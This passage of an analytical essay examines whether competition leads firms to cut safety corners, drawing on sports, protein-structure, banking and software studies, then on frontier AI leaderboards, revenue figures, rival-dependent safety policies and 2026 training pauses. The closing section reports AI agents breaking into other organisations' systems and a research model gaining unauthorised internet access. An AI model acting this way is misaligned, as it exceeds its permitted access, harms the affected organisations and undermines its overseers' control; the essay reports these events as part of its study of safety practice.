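Crashes are a noisy measure of risk-taking because another driver may cause them, and because drivers with similar standings may spend more of the race near one another. The study also doesn't test timing directly. Bothner and colleagues found the strongest effect when the standings were fairly settled, which is probably more common late in a season but can also occur earlier.

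Formula One provides better evidence on timing. Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, studied collisions between drivers. According to a summary by Greve, a management scholar, drivers of similar age collide especially often when they have similar status and when the stakes are high, as for highly ranked drivers near the end of the season. This is the clearest sign of a last sprint in these sports, though some of the collisions may come more from personal rivalry than from calculation about the title. Because Formula One holds a championship every year, the danger from a late-season rush would recur.

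### Races to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. They can improve the result by spending longer on the crystal or the model, but another team may publish the protein's structure first.

Coming second in a race to determine a protein's structure is a setback, but not a ruinous one. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that winners get more attention, but losers are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Each protein is therefore a small prize that goes mostly to the winner, and when one race ends, scientists move on to another.

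Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model this competition and test the model. In it, scientists invest more in starting projects that promise more credit. Anyone working on an important protein is therefore more likely to have a rival, and so stops work sooner. Because teams work in secret, nobody knows who is ahead or when a rival will finish. Teams can't wait until the end of the race is near to speed up, so the threat of a rival shortens the whole project.

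Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require scientists to deposit their results. The sample includes only the first structure of each protein. Hill and Stein needed to know how attractive each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, and how well the winning team did the work.

They call the first of these quantities "potential" and define it as a protein's predicted citation rank. To predict it, they started with more than 4,000 characteristics that scientists would know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism and gene it comes from, and how many papers already discuss it. They then used a statistical method to select the characteristics that best predicted how often other researchers would cite the resulting paper in its first three years. The prediction captures only about 18 percent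 of the variation in actual ranks.

Their quality index combines three measures. Resolution describes how much detail the X-ray data can reveal. R-free measures how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside while building it. The third measure counts places where the model bends in ways that real proteins seldom do. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't inflate them. The measures reflect how well a team did the work, regardless of the protein's importance.

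The time a team spent is harder to measure. Hill and Stein count the days between when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure, which leaves out the months spent growing crystals.

### Faster and worse

Hill and Stein compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. In university and company laboratories, a high-potential protein was about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished it about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The same lead scientists did worse work on their high-potential proteins than on their others, by about 0.5 standard deviations, so the result doesn't come only from careless scientists choosing those proteins.

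Differences in difficulty seem to explain only a small part of the gap in quality between important proteins and others. When Hill and Stein allowed for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, the gap shrank by only a tenth. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, so they have less reason to care about being first. The table compares high-potential with low-potential proteins in each kind of laboratory.

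| | University and company laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

If difficulty affects both kinds of laboratory equally, the last column shows the effect of competition. This assumption is the main weakness of the comparison, since the structural-genomics groups tend to work on smaller and less studied proteins. The quality of their structures also falls as potential rises. This may be because they face some competition too, in which case the last column understates the effect of competition, or because important proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

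The results are much weaker when Hill and Stein directly compare structures that ended up in a race with those that didn't. After adjusting for protein size, they find that the raced structures were no worse. They argue that this is because scientists react to the threat of a rival they can't see, whereas the data record only races in which two teams reached the last stage. To estimate the effect of that threat, they use the fact that human proteins attract more races than those of other species. A 3.3-percentage-point rise in the chance of a race goes with about two months less work and quality that is 0.2 standard deviations lower. This estimate is valid only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

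Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in a survey of structural biologists. They randomly assigned some to imagine a project on which another team was almost certainly working, and others to imagine one on which a rival was unlikely. Scientists who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but their score for planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields gave similar results. The random assignment makes this good evidence of cause and effect, but the projects were imaginary, and only about a tenth of the structural biologists who received the survey completed it.

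This is the best field evidence here for chronic corner-cutting, and it comes from a series of small prizes. A scientist who loses one race can enter the next, and the pressure returns with every important protein. However, ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups produced work of similar quality on proteins with low potential, and a large gap appeared only for those with high potential. Hill and Stein also combine many years of data, so their results don't show whether the gap changed in size over time.

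Other scientists later produced improved versions of the same structures, which closed about three quarters of the gap between the original quality and what Hill and Stein estimate the structural-genomics groups would have achieved. But improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting almost from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work caused by racing has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Until someone redoes a structure, users have only the rushed version. By one published standard, about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories had a resolution too poor for designing drugs, though competition caused only some of these shortfalls.

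### Banks with less to lose

The value of a bank's charter, its licence to do business, is in effect the bank's continuation value. Competition can reduce this value, which might make the bank less careful.

Deposit insurance encouraged American banks to take risks because, for decades, they paid the same rate for it whatever risks they took. If a risky loan did well, the bank's owners kept the gain, and if it ruined the bank, the insurance fund covered much of the loss. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of earning the owners $30 million or destroying a bank in which they have $10 million of capital. On average, they gain from taking it only if the bank's charter is worth less than $20 million.

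Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American bank failures were rare for decades and then rose in the 1980s. He argued that limits on competition had once made charters too valuable to risk. To test this, he compared large banks by the ratio of their assets' market value to their book value, which should be higher when a charter is worth more. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, for which depositors demand more interest if a bank might fail.

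However, the ratio also rises when a bank has good managers or good prospects, not just when it is protected from rivals, and good managers or prospects could themselves make the bank safer. Keeley also measures capital at market prices, so his figure includes some of the charter's value, and the two should rise together to some extent even if banks don't change their behaviour.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, showed that competition could also make banks safer. Earlier models assumed that banks chose how risky their investments were, but in practice borrowers choose many of the risks. A business paying a high interest rate on a loan keeps little of the profit from a safe project, so it has more reason to try a risky one. If competition lowers interest rates on loans, borrowers choose safer projects and fewer default.

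Lower interest rates also reduce what banks earn from borrowers who repay, which leaves them less to cover losses. *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) added this effect. In its model, more competition can make banks safer at first, then more likely to fail once the market is already very competitive.

The evidence from banking is also mixed. US states removed limits on opening new branches at different times, so Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency*, could compare banks before and after the change. Loan losses fell sharply once banks could open branches throughout a state. But new branches also let well-run banks displace badly run ones, so the result doesn't isolate how competition changes a given bank's choices. Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss (2009), in *Bank Competition and Financial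 Stability*, studied 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries. Banks with more market power made riskier loans but were less exposed to risk overall, and higher capital may have offset part of the extra loan risk.

Eroding profits can therefore weaken a bank's reasons for care, but competition also affects its safety in other ways and can make it safer or less safe overall. The study of 23 countries also suggests that a single precaution is a poor measure of safety, since a bank can make riskier loans and still be safer because it holds more capital.

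### Software companies that repair flaws faster

Software companies can fix some mistakes after a sale, and the "sell first, fix later" model by Arora, Caulkins and Telang predicts that competition makes them invest more in these fixes. Researchers can test this prediction with security flaws, because outsiders often discover them and record how long each company takes to respond.

*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined flaws that each affected several companies' products. Some of these companies were direct rivals, while others sold different kinds of software. A company released its patch sooner when more of its rivals shared the flaw, as one would expect if customers compare how quickly companies respond.

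But companies also responded faster when more firms in other markets shared the flaw. Those firms don't compete for the same customers, so rivalry can't explain this effect. A likely explanation is that the first patch reveals the flaw to attackers, which puts pressure on companies that haven't yet released their own. Some of the apparent benefit of rivalry may come from this fear of disclosure. Flaws that affect many companies may also be better known or easier to fix, so patches would arrive sooner regardless of competition.

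In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that publicly disclosing a software flaw raised the hazard rate of a patch to nearly two and a half times what it would otherwise have been. Companies also responded faster to severe flaws. The effect of disclosure is hard to isolate, because people may publish some flaws when they know a patch is on its way.

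Investors react to flaws as well. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, found that a software company lost about 0.6 percent of its market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its product. The loss was larger in competitive markets and when the company had no patch ready. Both results fit the idea that competition makes visible defects costly, though a fall in share price shows only what investors expect customers to do.

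These studies are the main evidence here of rivalry improving safety. But patches are an unusual precaution because releasing them quickly is usually safer, so a company hurrying to beat its rivals also protects its customers. Making a product safe before release takes time, so the same hurry can lead to both faster patches and worse testing, as the sell-first model predicts.

### When accidents are rare and outsiders suffer

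Customers can punish security flaws partly because the flaws are so common. Suppose, by contrast, that skipping safety tests doubles a product's chance of causing a disaster, from 1 in 1,000 per release to 2 in 1,000. After 100 releases, the chance of a clean record is 90 percent for a careful firm and 82 percent for a careless one. A customer who looked only at their records usually could not tell the two firms apart.

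Outside testers could help if they found smaller faults that predict the disaster. Security researchers do something similar when they publish a flaw before attackers have used it. Competitors could then tell customers about visible defects rather than a rare, hidden danger. This works only if the faults testers can find have the same causes as the disaster. Otherwise, firms may compete to remove visible faults while the serious danger stays the same.

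Making defects visible does little to prevent rushing if people lose more by being late than by having defects in their work. Structural biologists can judge one another's work better than most customers can judge a product, yet they still rushed their work on the proteins that promised the most credit. The Protein Data Bank has required automatic quality reports since 2013, but most of the structures that Hill and Stein studied are older, so their results don't show how much such reports help.

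The financial pressure on a firm to be safe also depends on who its risks would harm. Uninsured depositors can charge a risky bank more because they have a contract with it and their own money at stake. People who live near a dangerous factory can't raise its costs in the same way unless a court or regulator does it for them.

Repair is the hardest part of this evidence to generalize. Researchers can replace a poor protein structure with a better one years later, and a software patch can protect customers who install it before an attack. Neither case provides much evidence about a product whose first serious failure is irreversible.

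## Observed rewards in the frontier AI market

The theory predicts different behaviour in a race for one decisive prize than in a race for temporary profits, so it matters which kind of race AI developers are in. So far, a leading AI model keeps its place for weeks, while the company that built it can stay ahead for months and keep growing after losing the lead. People still disagree about whether a future lead could become permanent.

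### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, Claude 3 Opus and 16 later models had taken the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

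Models of creative destruction usually assume a constant replacement rate, which makes the median lead 69 percent of the mean. A median of seven weeks would then imply a mean of about ten weeks. But the 17 models led for only about 850 days in total, a mean of 50 days each, or about seven weeks. The data lack the very long leads that would pull the mean above the median. If leads ended at a constant rate and averaged 50 days, the chance that none of the 17 lasted more than 98 days would be only about 8 percent.

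So a model is probably more likely to lose the lead as it gets older, as it would if rivals released new models on fairly regular schedules. But the sample is small, and the latest lead was still running when the data ended. If rivals keep to their schedules, a developer that spends two extra weeks on testing gives up more than a quarter of an average lead.

Some of these changes at the top mean little. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's later table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0. The error range for both models is about 158 to 170, so the index can't be used to tell which is better. Epoch AI says several leads would become moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

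### Companies keep the lead for longer

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024. That is true of models, but a company often overtakes itself. By Epoch AI's scores, these models led in succession from December 2025:

| Model | Release date | Score | Days until the next leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
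| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Still leading in June |

All four models belong to OpenAI, so the company led for at least six months, although each model it replaced had led for less than two. Its margin was sometimes tiny. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, and Claude scored 0.3 points less.

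Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of company since GPT-4 came out, or roughly one every three and a half months. This turnover is still fast, but about half as fast as that of models.

OpenAI's record looks more like the economic models in which a leader keeps innovating to protect its position than like Howitt and Aghion's, in which the leader does no research. The short life of an AI model is therefore a poor measure of what a company stands to lose. An AI model that leads for seven weeks may earn about seven weeks of extra profit, but a company that replaces its own model can keep the customers.

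### Cheaper models and open copies

New models also reduce what developers can charge for old capabilities. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, an improvement on Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A customer satisfied with the older model can now get at least the same quality for less. Competition or lower running costs may explain the price cut.

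Open-weight models add to this pressure. Their developers publish the models' parameters, so other companies can run them and compete on price. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

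In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong considers a claim that the top model's advantage over the rest has shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent. He argues that, if so, the market is no longer winner-take-all. His conclusion may be right, but the percentages are weak evidence for it because the ECI has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score would shrink the percentages without changing any model.

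In the worked comparison, testing cost a firm much less when rivals could catch up only by copying its released product. AI developers face both rivals that copy and rivals that progress independently, but none of these figures separates the two.

### Revenue grows while models lose their lead

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports them from the amended prospectus, so they are the company's own figures. Revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. The nine-month total was $33.24 billion, about 13 times that of a year earlier. Subtracting the two reported quarters leaves about $4.7 billion for the first.

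By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led for all but at most a few weeks of the first half of that period. Anthropic still grew very quickly while slightly behind. This contradicts the simplest creative-destruction model, in which a firm that loses the lead earns nothing.

Rent is extra profit, however, so revenue alone doesn't show that a company earns it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. An operating loss also doesn't show that leading models earn no rent, since a company may spend what today's model earns on building the next one.

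Costs have grown more slowly than revenue. Compute and infrastructure expenses were $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, higher in the nine months than a year earlier. These figures imply that they fell from about 170 percent of revenue to a little under 60 percent.

### Do customers switch?

A company can keep its position without the best model if its customers find it hard to switch. Anthropic reports that its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. If this figure and total revenue cover comparable periods, customers it had a year ago now provide roughly 70 percent of its revenue.

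This is evidence that customers stay, but not that they are locked in. Their spending with other AI developers may have grown just as fast, and a customer can split its work between several developers. The number of products each customer uses is slightly better evidence of lock-in. Among customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, the share using both Anthropic's platform for software developers and at least one of its applications rose from around 30 percent to more than 50 percent in nine months. A customer that relies on several products has more to replace if it leaves, but the most satisfied customers are also the most likely to buy several.

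Customers also seem to respond to quality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the original prospectus, attributes slower growth in the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Revenue grew by 47 percent that quarter, after growing by 145 percent in the one before. Mowshowitz notes that some people blame seasonal demand instead, and growth of 145 percent a quarter could hardly have lasted anyway. The slowdown fits the idea that customers send new work to whichever company has the better model but don't immediately move their existing work.

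Users of Lotus 1-2-3 were similarly patient, and AI customers have even more reason to wait because the next upgrade may be only weeks away.

There is less evidence on data advantages. A developer with more users may learn more about what they need and train a better model. But rivals can also train their own models on a popular model's answers, a practice called distillation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It is unclear whether the leader or its followers learn more from the leader's popularity.

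### How a short lead could become a lasting one

The main reason to expect a decisive prize is that AI can help build better AI. If the leading company's models speed up its research more than rivals' models speed up theirs, its lead grows, and the larger lead speeds up its research further. According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code by September 2026. This figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, because writing code is only part of the work and people may still have to choose experiments and check results.

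Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models when such a lead would last. It compares two economies, a leader and a follower, which can differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Leaving out hardware and the initial head start, the model has two equations:

yearly change in quality gap = a × quality gap + β × usage gap

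yearly change in usage gap = b × usage gap + ρ × quality gap

If imitation closes the gaps, a and b are negative. If better AI speeds up its own improvement by enough to outweigh imitation, a is positive and the quality gap widens by itself. But the gaps can widen even if a and b are both negative, because the leader learns from wider use (measured by β) and better quality widens use (measured by ρ). This happens when βρ is greater than ab.

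If imitation alone would close each gap at 20 percent a year, ab is 0.04. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's scenarios, because their product is 0.81, but it disappears if both are 0.1, which makes the product 0.01. Nobody has good estimates of β or ρ, so Sytsma draws them at random between 0 and 1.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which the leader had a head start of three months to two years. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of those cases.

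These shares aren't real-world probabilities. Sytsma draws *a* from the range −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, so AI progress is self-reinforcing by assumption in about five eighths of the simulations. The results imply that nearly four fifths of those simulations ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. The share that end in such a gap therefore depends mostly on whether AI progress is assumed to be self-reinforcing, which is the assumption people disagree about most.

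The model also describes economies rather than companies. Ideas probably spread faster between companies, since researchers change jobs and customers can quickly try several AI models. But unlike an economy, a company can run out of money and disappear.

Even in these simulations, the leader takes about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap when AI progress is self-reinforcing. In Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, leads that will last and leads that will fade follow the same path at first. A company in such a race might therefore pass the decisive point without knowing it, and competitors can't speed up to reach that point first if they don't know where it is.

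### The argument that there is no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no endpoint and that knowledge leaks too easily for a lead to last. They write mainly about the United States and China, but many of their examples concern companies. Google invented and published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

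They also say that AI products have few network effects, which exist when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but a language model can write a contract just as well for its only customer. They admit there are strong arguments on both sides about whether companies could build lasting advantages in other ways, such as through cost or reliability.

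Their examples show that rivals have caught up in the past, when AI did much less of the research. Arbel and Tokson answer that self-improvement produces a lasting lead only if returns are exponential. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, so they think a follower would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

The shape of returns can affect whether a leader keeps its advantage. Suppose a leader starts improving its AI automatically one year before its rival. If capability doubles every six months for both, the leader is always four times as capable. If capability instead grows with the square root of time, the leader is 41 percent ahead when it has been improving for two years and its rival for one, but only 5 percent ahead eight years later, though the rival never fully catches up.

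Hardware shortages could also help the leader. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in advanced chip-making equipment and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories, capital and practical skill. Frontier AI is coming to depend on some of the same things. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. In Sytsma's model, 80 of the 82 hundredfold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing AI progress occurred because leaders turned income into hardware faster than followers could. But Anthropic may not be the company that benefits. It warns in its prospectus that some of its rivals for computing power have far more money and make their own chips, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

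### What developers believe about the prize

A company decides how carefully to test based on what it expects to win or lose, so its beliefs matter even if they are wrong. Anthropic's prospectus describes both kinds of race. It says the company's success depends largely on its ability to keep developing the most advanced models, which is what a firm in a continuing race would say. But Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that reading, Anthropic sees at least some chance that an advance will settle the competition.

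A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what a company believes. Lawyers fill it with warnings so that investors can't later complain, and a company selling shares also has reason to exaggerate its prospects. The company's goals may also differ from those in the models. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI.

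Beliefs about a race can also help to create one. Arbel and Tokson argue that this happens between countries, as each side's spending convinces the other that the race is real. Something similar could happen between companies if each takes its rivals' purchases of computing power as a sign that they expect a decisive prize.

### Temporary profits with a chance of a prize

The evidence best fits a mix of both kinds of reward. Developers now compete for profits that rivals erode, and they may also see some chance that a coming generation of models will decide the contest. The worked comparison of safety testing can include both. In one of its examples, a firm with a rent of $600 million that decayed by 2 percent a day tested for 17 days. Suppose the firm also believes that the first company to finish this generation has a small chance of winning a $100 billion prize, and that its rival has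 a 0.1 percent chance of finishing each day. An accident would still cost the firm $4 billion, but the firm would keep the prize.

| Chance that this generation is decisive | Cost of the first day's delay | Testing | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | 17 days | 4.3% |
| 1% | $13 million | 14 days | 5.1% |
| 5% | $17 million | 4 to 5 days | 8.0% |
| 8% | $20 million | None | 10% |

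The 8 percent threshold depends on the invented numbers, but in a mixed race even a small chance of a decisive prize can matter more to a firm than the profits it is sure to earn.

The timing of any corner-cutting then depends on how the firm's beliefs change. If it thinks each generation is slightly more likely to be decisive than the last, it tests a little less with every release. If one striking result convinces it that the next model will be decisive, it could abruptly cut most of its testing.

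## Observed safety work across successive AI releases

A race for temporary profits with some chance of a decisive prize could produce steady neglect of safety, a late rush, or both. Finding out which has happened at AI developers would require measuring safety work the same way across many releases, and no developer seems to publish such measurements. The public record consists of press reports of hurried testing, written policies that let companies respond to rivals, and a run of pauses and delays in 2026.

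### What would count as evidence

The most direct measure would be how many days a developer tests each model before release. The time between the end of training and the launch is a rougher measure, because a finished model may wait for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips to run it on.

Two proposals would make such figures public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider test results before deployment. A vague statement meets the minimum, but full credit requires a rough figure, such as a number of days. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that developers publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review that the team had defined in advance. Each developer would also announce beforehand which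 parts of the review must be complete before it takes the next step.

The shortfall would be the time a review needs minus the time the developer allows for it. If a full review takes 40 days, a developer that allows 25 days at every release has a chronic shortfall, while one that allows 40 days until the last release and then only five has sprinted. Showing that rivalry was the cause would also require figures for releases the same company made when its lead was secure.

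The first two weeks of testing might reveal very little about a new kind of danger, although the worked comparison assumed that the first days remove the most risk. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators who get three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. But longer access may delay the release, and if the developer keeps changing the model in the last weeks, the evaluators end up testing something different from what customers get.

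Safety reports are easier to date, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the report's publication date. But this comparison only measures disclosure. A company may have tested thoroughly and written up the results late, or published on time after a week of hurried work. Independent scorecards have a similar problem, because a grade can rise when a company discloses more or when the graders change their criteria. They also usually grade whole companies rather than individual releases.

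Evidence that a company weakened a safeguard just after a rival's release would bear most directly on racing. Finding it would require a dated record of the safeguards on each model, and developers don't describe their safeguards consistently enough to compile one.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Several outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and that the tests had become less thorough and less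 well resourced. These accounts all come from one investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence, though a fairly good one because it has eight sources.

In 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI behave as intended, left the company after disagreeing with its leaders about safety. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* says the 2025 report appears to support his view that the company had put products ahead of safety. His departure is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show how many days of safety work any release received.

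Testing times from only two dates can't distinguish the predictions. Testing time would fall from six months to about six days if it halved at each of five successive releases, but also if it was cut once and then stayed the same. Repeated halving would look like the early part of a long decline, while a single cut would look like the start of a chronic shortfall. GPT-4 is also an awkward starting point because OpenAI had two reasons to test it for longer. The model was a large step beyond its predecessor, and OpenAI was not yet under much pressure from rivals with similar models.

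Better methods could explain some of the fall in testing time. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules combined automated tests with closer examination by experts, according to the news site AiNews. One firm in the worked comparison tested for 17 days. If its testing worked ten times as fast, it would test for only six days, and its risk of an accident would fall from 4.3 to 0.5 percent. So a much shorter test can be safer. But the people who spoke to the Financial Times described less thorough work, which automation alone wouldn't explain.

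Other precautions increased in 2025. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks that year. Several developers also added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company can cut one precaution while adding another, like the banks that made riskier loans but held more capital. The 2025 record supports the claim that OpenAI tested for less time, but not the broader claim that developers took less care overall.

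### Rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take their competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its main set of rules for dangerous capabilities, says that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to AiNews, the company must first confirm that the risks have changed, disclose the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rest of the industry's. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* connects the clause to growing pressure to release models faster.

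The clause resembles the conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which a player works safely until its rival doesn't, but OpenAI promises not to go as low as the rival. Suppose two companies both rate 80 on a scale of protection and one drops to 50. Under the clause, the other may drop to 51 but not below. If both companies follow such a rule, neither lowers its protection first, so the repeated cuts that Armstrong and colleagues describe don't start. But one careless developer can lower the limit for every company with such a clause.

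In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This rule is a cruder version of the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where safety rises gradually with the lead instead of changing at a threshold.

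The leading models are often too close for Epoch AI's index to separate them, so a rule like this could leave a company with no obligation to pause for most of a continuing race. If everyone adopted it, the shortfall would be largest when the leaders were level and smallest when one was clearly ahead. The largest shortfall could recur many times, or happen just once near a finish. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause when the race is close but no longer commits it to do so, and by November the company had delayed its work anyway.

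Both rules describe what a company might do. They are stronger evidence than an outsider's guess that the companies expected competition to affect their safety decisions, but they don't show that either company released a model with weaker safeguards as a result.

Competition can also raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a competitive "race to the bottom" is very real but that Anthropic can counteract it through recruitment. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This mechanism works through competition for staff instead of customers, and none of the innovation models above includes it. The evidence for it is Amodei's own experience. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,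 Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

### The pauses of 2026

Much stronger evidence of restraint appeared in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) accessed other organisations' computers without permission. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also reached four other services.

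OpenAI slowed down in stages. It immediately stopped some research uses of its most advanced models. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

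Anthropic became the second leading developer to announce a pause in some of its training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. The article also lists break-ins by models from Meta and Google during security tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

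OpenAI paused training again that month, this time after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the second pause in three months. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October. During that time OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried about the model acting without authorisation.

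On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and security. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

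| Date in 2026 | Restraint | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run | A break-in by its agents, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| By early September | Anthropic pauses some training | Break-ins by its own models and by OpenAI's |
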